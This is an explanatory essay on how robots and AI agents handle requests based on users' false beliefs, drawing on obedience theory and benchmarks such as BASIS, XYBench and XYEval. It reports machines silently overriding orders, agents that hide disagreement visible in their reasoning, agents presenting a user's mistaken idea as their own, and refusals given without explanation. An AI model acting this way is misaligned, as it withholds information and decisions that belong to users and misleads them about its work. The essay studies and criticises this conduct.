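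In one example from Evans and colleagues, a man takes a roundabout route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. He may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or he may have been avoiding the doughnut shop on the direct route. His route suggests that he likes noodles if he was confident the noodle shop was open, but reveals nothing about whether he likes them if he didn't think it was open. When the researchers asked people to explain routes like this, false beliefs and plain preferences scored higher than temptation, as in the program's calculations. The researchers also found that a few actions often fit several sets of preferences.

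Suppose that 80 percent of a driverless taxi's passengers want only to catch the 6:10 train to the coast, which leaves from the south station. A quarter of these train passengers wrongly believe it leaves from the north station and ask to go there. The other 20 percent of the taxi's passengers want to go to the north station for another reason, such as meeting a friend, and ask for it 90 percent of the time.

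Out of 100 passengers, 20 ask for the north station by mistake (80 × 0.25) and 18 ask for it because they want to go there (20 × 0.9). About 53 percent of these requests (20 in 38) are therefore mistakes. The taxi would take 18 passengers to the wrong place if it silently took all 38 to the south station, and 20 if it obeyed. With the figures used for Fred's boxes, 53 percent is slightly too low for silent substitution to beat obedience, and telling the passenger beats both.

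The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| | Mistaken | Want the north station | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 18 | 53% |
| Only 5 percent of train passengers have the wrong station | 4 | 18 | 18% |
| The passenger also mentions the 6:10 | 18 | 1.8 | 91% |

The second row shows why a helper should take odd requests more literally from people who are rarely wrong. The third row assumes that 90 percent of mistaken passengers mention the train and 10 percent of the others do. After each new piece of behaviour, the helper multiplies the weight of each explanation by the probability of that behaviour if the explanation were true. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a program that does this, starting from a list of every combination of goal and starting situation.

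Behaviour alone may not be enough to estimate these percentages. A passenger who always goes to the north station could prefer it or could be wrong about her train every time. In a simulated test by Reddy and colleagues, a program that learned people's aims and their beliefs about the rules at the same time did much worse than one that learned the beliefs first, from tasks with known aims. A taxi can likewise learn the passenger's aim by asking where she is going after the station.

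### When inference beats obedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what a person prefers and does whatever seems best by those preferences. They proved that if the second robot has a correct model of the person, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better unless the person always gives the best possible order.

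Obeying is always one of the second robot's options, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that were best anyway. In the long run it can gain more when the person makes many errors, but the gain comes more slowly because that person's orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, a coffee robot might keep track only of price and taste, and have learned that its owner likes cheap coffee. One evening she orders decaf, which costs more and tastes about the same. The robot cannot represent her wish to sleep, so it treats the order as an error and makes regular coffee, when an obedient robot would have served her better by making the decaf.

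In simulations, robots whose models left out relevant features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the always-obedient robots. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the features a program considers inevitably leave out things people care about.

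Milli and colleagues suggest a test for such gaps in a robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether it would have chosen each ordered action if that order had been its only evidence. For the type of robot they recommend, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is often no, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

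The people in the model know what they want and have no false beliefs, but they sometimes give a bad order at random, though worse orders are less likely. Random errors tend to cancel out over time, while a false belief keeps producing the same error.

Suppose a passenger books four taxis to the north station in advance. If the 80 percent of passengers who want the train ask for the north station by mistake one time in four, at random, hardly any of them would do so four times in a row, and the chance that this passenger was mistaken is about 2 percent. But if a quarter of them have a lasting false belief that the train leaves from there, that quarter will make the same mistake all four times, and the chance is about 60 percent. A robot designed to treat all errors as random will therefore assign a higher probability to her wanting the north station each time she repeats her mistake.

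A robot with a correct model of a person's false beliefs would still do at least as well as an obedient one, for the same reason as before. But the proof compares only obeying with overriding. In the proof, the robot can't tell her anything, and its score includes no penalty for ignoring her.

### Robots that show or tell

Much recent work on assistive robots has moved away from helping users without telling them what the machine has inferred. In *shared autonomy*, a user and a machine jointly control a device such as a robot arm, often because the user has a motor impairment. The machine guesses which object the user is reaching for and helps move the arm towards it. These machines are uncertain about the user's goal and aren't correcting a false belief, but experiments with them show the problems that arise when users don't know what the machine has concluded.

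Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, had 20 people steer towards one of two targets that lay close together. When the machine helped along the shortest path, participants recognised halfway through only 38 percent of trials that it had identified their target. That figure rose to between 96 and 99 percent when the machine moved in a way that made its guess obvious. In a test with a real robot arm and 15 other participants, the clearer movements reduced users' effort by 27 percent, but each task took 12 percent longer. The study didn't test cases where the machine is confident in a wrong guess. Clear movement might expose such an error sooner, but Liu and colleagues warn that a wrong guess backed by strong assistance could also be harder to resist.

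Users seem to prefer being told what a robot has guessed about their goal. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) gave 25 people several versions of the same robot assistance. When a screen or a voice identified the object the robot was aiming for, its guesses matched users' goals more often and changed less. Only 8 percent of participants in one task and 4 percent in the other preferred assistance that hid its guess. Listing every possible target with a confidence score brought no consistent further benefit.

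Even correct help can have drawbacks. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, a study of 24 people, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) found that giving the robot more control improved performance but weakened people's sense that they were causing what happened. They also cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were more satisfied with manual control than with full automation, even though manual control took more effort.

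Machines that look for false beliefs now often leave the person to act on the correction. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated users who forget what they have seen in a maze. Their assistant estimates how forgetful a user is. It learned to leave users with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful ones of what they saw, and to suggest moves to the most forgetful, who would forget a reminder at once, much as Edith forgets the news about her mother. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) estimates which objects a person is wrong about and tells them about the ones that matter to their task.

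In *MindHelper* (2026), a simulated household robot does nothing about a person's false belief until the belief hinders them. When David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot takes the apple out of the refrigerator and hands it to him. The robot doesn't explain, but David can see that he has the apple he was looking for.

### Choosing a thruster and choosing a destination

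Silent correction seems harmless in the lander game partly because warnings would come too late to be useful. With assistance, players gave 84 commands a minute, or about one every 0.7 seconds, so the lander would already have moved by the time a warning about each command arrived.

The players also had little reason to care which engine fired, because they wanted thrust only to move the lander. Hardly any of them were like the 20 percent of taxi passengers who want the north station for its own sake. If the system misjudged a movement, the player could see the result and give another command almost at once.

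These conditions can fail even in steering. An expert who already allows for real gravity would get too much thrust from a system that expected a beginner's mistake. A player who wants to learn how the lander really flies would also be better off without the help.

Machines that silently correct a user's mistake fail more often when the user has thought about the request. Suppose the pilot of a lander has ten minutes to spare and orders it to land at site 3 because she believes there is ice there. The computer has newer survey data showing that the ice is at site 5. Adjusting the thrusters on the way to site 3 would help her do what she decided, but quietly flying to site 5 would change the decision, and she may have had other reasons for choosing site 3, such as an instrument she needs to collect. The computer can't learn those reasons from the way she handles the controls, but it has ten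 minutes to tell her about the ice.

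## What AI assistants do when asked for the wrong fix

Leo runs a Python program and gets an error because the program can't find a module, a file of ready-made code. He assumes the package containing the module is missing, so he asks an AI coding agent to reinstall it. But the package is already installed. Leo's computer has two Python environments, which are separate collections of installed packages, and he is running the program in the wrong one. If the agent reinstalls the package where it already is, the error will come back.

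*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to introduce a benchmark that tests how AI models handle requests based on false beliefs. A coding agent usually has time to check the facts and tell the user, unlike the lander system, which had less than a second to react to each command.

### Leo's mistake in symbols

Ruan and colleagues describe each case with four main variables:

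- *o*, the observation, is what the user has seen. Leo has seen the error message.
- *b*, the belief, is what the user concludes from it. Leo thinks the package is missing.
- *s\**, the true state, is that the package is installed but the program is running in another environment.
- *g*, the request, is to reinstall the package.

They add a profile of the user's background and preferences, which for Leo would include a shaky understanding of environments. A mismatch exists if *b* contains an assumption that matters to the task and is false in *s\**.

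The model receives *o* and *g*, sometimes with the first five or ten turns of an earlier conversation. It has to infer the belief and the profile, then propose a solution. In principle, this is the same Bayesian inference researchers have used to explain people's actions by their wants and beliefs together. In the terms used for the taxi passenger, *g* is the request as made, and the false part of *b* is the mistaken premise. No variable represents what Leo would decide if the agent told him about the environments.

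The benchmark has 390 cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about software, 100 about education and 70 about culture. A language model wrote them by adapting existing test material. In one culture case, a cook tries to dissolve Chinese sesame paste in boiling water because he thinks it works like stock concentrate. The model InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to help it mix. GPT-5 corrected the cook's assumption and recommended a better way to prepare the paste.

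Another language model marks each answer against a checklist, and the score is the percentage of items the answer covers. The table gives average scores for solutions across the four subjects, calculated from the published results.

| | Asked only to help | Told to consider the user's beliefs | Told to consider them, with ten turns of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 37 | 68 |
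| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 38 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 31 | 62 |

All four models did better when told to consider the user's beliefs. The improvement doesn't seem to come just from longer reasoning, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 26 when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Giving models the user's actual belief and profile also generally improved their solutions, while giving them another user's made the solutions worse on average.

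Seeing the conversation helped even more, which suggests that the low scores in the first two columns are partly due to a lack of evidence. Leo's error message doesn't show which environment he is using, but a real coding agent could run a command to find out.

### How often real instructions go wrong

All the users in these 390 cases are mistaken, so the benchmark can't show how common such requests are. To estimate that, Ruan and colleagues used real coding sessions described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). They removed repetitive sessions, randomly chose 100 with more than eight turns, and asked people with strong software expertise to label them.

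In 53 sessions, the instruction was complete and correct. In the other 47, it left something out (24 sessions), contained a material error (14) or did both (9). The annotators thought following the instruction literally would achieve only part of the task in 28 of these sessions and couldn't meet the user's real requirements in the other 19.

The 47 percent figure overestimates how often requests rest on a mistake. Someone can forget to mention a requirement without believing anything false, and only 23 of the 100 instructions contained an error. Selecting long sessions may also have raised the figure, because a session can end quickly if the first instruction works. The annotators could read the whole session, so they knew the outcome, which the agent didn't know when it received the instruction. Ruan and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with one another.

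In 22 of the 47 flawed cases, the agent followed the instruction literally. In 16, it asked for clarification but stayed within the user's mistaken view of the problem. In the other 9, or 19.1 percent, it noticed the problem and acted on it. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 33 percent.

An agent could also tell Leo that the package is already installed, ask whether he wants to switch environments, and wait for his answer. The annotators had no separate label for this response, so the 19.1 percent doesn't show how often agents informed users and let them decide.

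The full SWE-chat dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers chose to share their logs and may not be typical users. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accounts for about 69 percent of the data. Baumann and colleagues found that it stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back in about half.

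So users often notice when something has gone wrong, but they usually push back only after the agent has acted. Even then, they may not understand why the result was wrong. Leo could see the same error after the reinstall and ask the agent to reinstall the package again.

### Answering the question or solving the problem

Programmers call Leo's kind of request an *XY problem*. A person asks for help with X, the solution they have in mind, when they need help with Y, the underlying problem. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 8,115 questions of this kind, such as how to drive a screw with a hammer. The researchers generated about three-quarters of them from how-to guides and took most of the rest from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

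On the Stack Overflow questions, the five models tested addressed the stated request in 75 to 86 percent of answers and the underlying goal in 59 to 71 percent. They identified the misconception in 47 to 60 percent of answers, compared with 79 percent for human answers on the site. But the human answers had an advantage, because the researchers selected discussions in which somebody had already spotted the mistake and mentioned an XY problem.

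Their measure also counts a misconception as identified if the answer just recommends the better method, without explaining what was wrong with the first. Someone who asked about a hammer will notice that the answer recommends a screwdriver. But if an agent working on Leo's computer changed his environment without explaining, he might never notice the change.

Humans did less well on Stack Overflow questions by a stricter standard. Yerukola and colleagues call an answer *fully cooperative* if it identifies the misconception and offers solutions to both the stated request and the underlying goal, without mainly promoting the solution to the stated request. On Stack Overflow, 18 percent of human answers met this standard, compared with 20 to 28 percent of the models' answers. The human answers more often focused on the better method. On everyday questions that the researchers collected by hand,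 33 percent of human answers were fully cooperative, compared with 17 to 25 percent of the models' answers.

A fully cooperative answer is the closest of these to informing someone and letting them decide, because it gives them both options and a reason to prefer one. The models could usually recognise the more helpful answer, choosing one that addressed the underlying problem over a literal one for 71 to 84 percent of the Stack Overflow questions.

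### Plausible bad advice

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, a Google DeepMind study, tested whether bad advice misleads AI models, including agents that can check the facts for themselves. For most of the tests, a language model that had seen the correct solution wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion, which the researchers added to an existing task. An instruction to fix a bug might now include "I think" followed by a wrong explanation of the cause. The underlying task and the scoring stayed the same, so the researchers could measure the effect of the advice as a relative change:

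(score with the suggestion − original score) / original score

On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the number Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell from 60 to 32. This relative drop of 46.7 percent was the largest for any full benchmark in the study. The table shows the changes on three of the six benchmarks.

| | Customer service | Fixing bugs | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.9% | −10.9% | −46.7% |
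| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −37.2% | −9.2% | −34.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −26.5% | −10.5% | −20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −11.2% | −16.1% | −9.1% |
| GPT 5.5 | −22.7% | −20.5% | −24.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was generally the most resistant, though the Gemini models lost less when fixing bugs. Comparisons between companies are rough because Claude and GPT attempted fewer tasks on several benchmarks. On the command-line tasks, each Gemini model wrote the misleading suggestions for its own test, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote them for Claude and GPT.

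A suggestion is also weaker than Leo's request. Someone who says "I think the bug is in this file" wants the bug fixed wherever it is, so an agent that looks elsewhere is still doing what they asked. The results therefore show how easily agents can be misled about facts, but they are much weaker evidence of whether agents would carry out a firm instruction based on a mistake.

In the customer-service tests, the request is closer to a firm instruction. A language model plays a customer who proposes an unhelpful action and confirms it if the agent agrees. In one case, a customer wants to change his small T-shirts to purple, then remarks that cancelling the order would solve his problem. The agent asks him to confirm, cancels the order and refunds $2,772.44.

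Wu and colleagues treat this as a failure because the customer didn't get what he originally wanted. But he did confirm the cancellation, and a real customer might have changed his mind. The agent's mistake was not asking why he thought cancelling would help. Without that question, he was no better informed when he confirmed the cancellation than when he requested it.

### Noticing a mistake without mentioning it

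In the standard customer-service test, the simulated customer gives way as soon as the agent objects. Wu and colleagues also tried a *pedantic* customer, who gives way only after a full explanation. This made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop on airline tasks grew from 47.6 to 52.4 percent, equivalent to two more failures in 50 tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better on retail tasks with the pedantic customer.

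Instructing the agents to expect insistence and explain their objections helped much more. Gemini 3.7 Flash's drop on airline tasks with the pedantic customer shrank from 53.3 to 15.6 percent. But explaining didn't always work. One agent correctly refused to refund a completed flight, but transferred the call when the customer asked, "Are you calling me a liar?" and demanded a supervisor.

A general warning about XY problems had mixed results. With the warning, Gemini 3.7 Flash's performance no longer dropped on the command-line tasks, and its drop in customer service shrank from 26.5 to 7.3 percent. Its drop on bug fixing hardly changed, from 10.5 to 9.3 percent. A warning about the exact bad suggestion usually worked better, but a developer would have to know the user's mistake in advance to write one.

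The researchers also used a language model to compare the agents' written reasoning with what they told the customer. On average, the reasoning contained disagreement with the customer's idea in 92.1 percent of the customer-service conversations. But Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't express its disagreement to the customer in 23.0 percent of those conversations, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 30.8 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33.8 percent. Instructions to explain objections to a pedantic customer reduced the three rates to between 7.5 and 10.1 percent.

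Across the benchmarks, agents that wrongly agreed with a suggestion most often accepted it as fact without examining it. Some coding agents described the user's suggestion as their own idea. After a user proposed a wrong fix, one agent wrote, "Initially, I thought this was just a data cleaning problem". A user who reads this may not realise that the mistaken idea was theirs, and may make the same suggestion next time.

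### Correcting a user and leaving them the decision

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models paragraphs that each contained one piece of misinformation and no explicit request. The models scored an average of only 39.6 percent for correcting the misinformation. Most companies' models typically neither mentioned the error nor repeated it. xAI's models scored highest, at 50.6 percent.

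The same benchmark tests whether models leave important decisions to the user. A simulated user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. The xAI models, which were the best at correcting misinformation, scored lowest at 17.8 percent, while Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 percent. A model that readily corrects misinformation may therefore also readily make users' decisions for them.

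But these simulated users have asked the model to decide. Someone who makes that request while understanding the model's limits well has chosen who will decide, much like the passenger who tells her regular driver to correct her mistakes. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model would override users who wanted to decide for themselves.

An older study shows that models can have the relevant facts and still not use them. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write a persuasive letter warning people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and advising them to take the generic version instead. The two names refer to the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen do. The models had matched such names almost perfectly in earlier tests, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B for 47.

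Chen and colleagues recorded separately whether each model wrote the letter and whether it explained the mistake. When the prompt allowed refusal and told the models to recall how the names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and correctly explained why for 94 percent of the drugs. With the same prompt, Llama 3 8B refused 66 percent of the requests without giving the right explanation. A user who gets such a refusal still thinks the two drugs are different and may ask another assistant.

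Training GPT-4o mini on 300 examples made it refuse all 100 similar requests about cancer drugs, and it gave the correct reason in 79 of those refusals. It also failed to carry out 5 of 20 reasonable requests. The requested letter would mislead other people, so there is a non-paternalistic reason to refuse to write it. A user who heard the truth and still wanted the letter would have no right to the model's help in spreading a false claim.

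The five models in the drug study date from 2023 and 2024. The tests of false beliefs and bad advice cover much newer models, but not GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which OpenAI and Anthropic had announced by September 2026.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and attend to people's underlying goals while respecting their right to make decisions that are theirs to make. If a course of action seems mistaken, Claude should say so and then respect the person's final decision. It may also suggest another way to reach their goal, but it shouldn't do something other than what they asked for unless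 they ask it to.

These rules favour telling Leo. Claude would use what he would ask for if informed as a guide to what to suggest, then follow his decision once he has been told. Most helpers in the lottery experiments were similarly willing to inform people but not to impose an option on them.

An agent told not to read requests too literally must still use judgement. It can check which environment is active without asking Leo, because checking changes nothing. Changing the project's default environment is riskier, because Leo may be using the current one deliberately, for example to test whether his program installs properly on a new computer. In that case he needs the package installed there, and switching environments would ruin his test.

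OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which has changed substantially since the first version in 2024, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Under the February 2025 version, models should consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording. A model that is fixing one bug should usually point out any others it notices, even if it doesn't fix them. If the user's general direction seems unwise, the model can politely raise its concern while respecting the user's autonomy. This guidance also supports telling the user about a possible mistake, and the bug example discourages silently doing more than the user asked.

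OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that the spec balances user autonomy with precautions against harm, so a user's informed decision doesn't always determine what the model will do. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* points out that OpenAI classifies misunderstanding a user's goal as a problem of misaligned goals, whereas an execution error is a mistake in carrying out a task the model has understood. An agent that treated reinstalling the package as Leo's real goal would have a misaligned goal even if it reinstalled the package perfectly.

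These documents state what the companies want, but the models don't always behave that way. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate at fixing bugs still fell by 16 percent when the user offered bad advice.

### What the tests count as success

Most of these benchmarks reward an agent for reaching a goal the researchers chose in advance. In the bad-advice tests, an agent that quietly ignores the advice and fixes the right file gets the same score as one that explains the user's mistake. Wu and colleagues analysed disagreement separately, but it didn't affect the scores.

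Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, tested agents with difficult simulated users and excluded conversations in which the user departed from the assigned goal. This sensibly avoids blaming agents for the simulator's errors, but real people change their goals when they learn something new. For example, a taxi passenger who hears that her train leaves from a distant station may decide to go home.

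Ruan and colleagues' checklists require an answer to refute the user's misconception explicitly, so an agent that silently fixed Leo's problem should lose marks. But the checklists don't test whether the agent let him choose what to do next.

Suppose 100 people send Leo's request. If they knew the facts, 80 would want to switch environments and 20 would still want the package installed in their current one. An agent that switches environments for everyone without telling them gets 80 right, while one that explains and waits can get all 100 right if the users believe it and reply. But a benchmark that included only the 80 mistaken users would give silent switching a perfect score. If the test also ended before anyone could reply, the agent that waited would score zero.

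A better test would include all 100 users and let them answer. It would record whether the agent told them the relevant fact before making the change and whether it then followed their decision. It should also count unnecessary questions, because a user who leaves an agent working overnight will be annoyed if it stops after a minute to ask something it could have checked itself.
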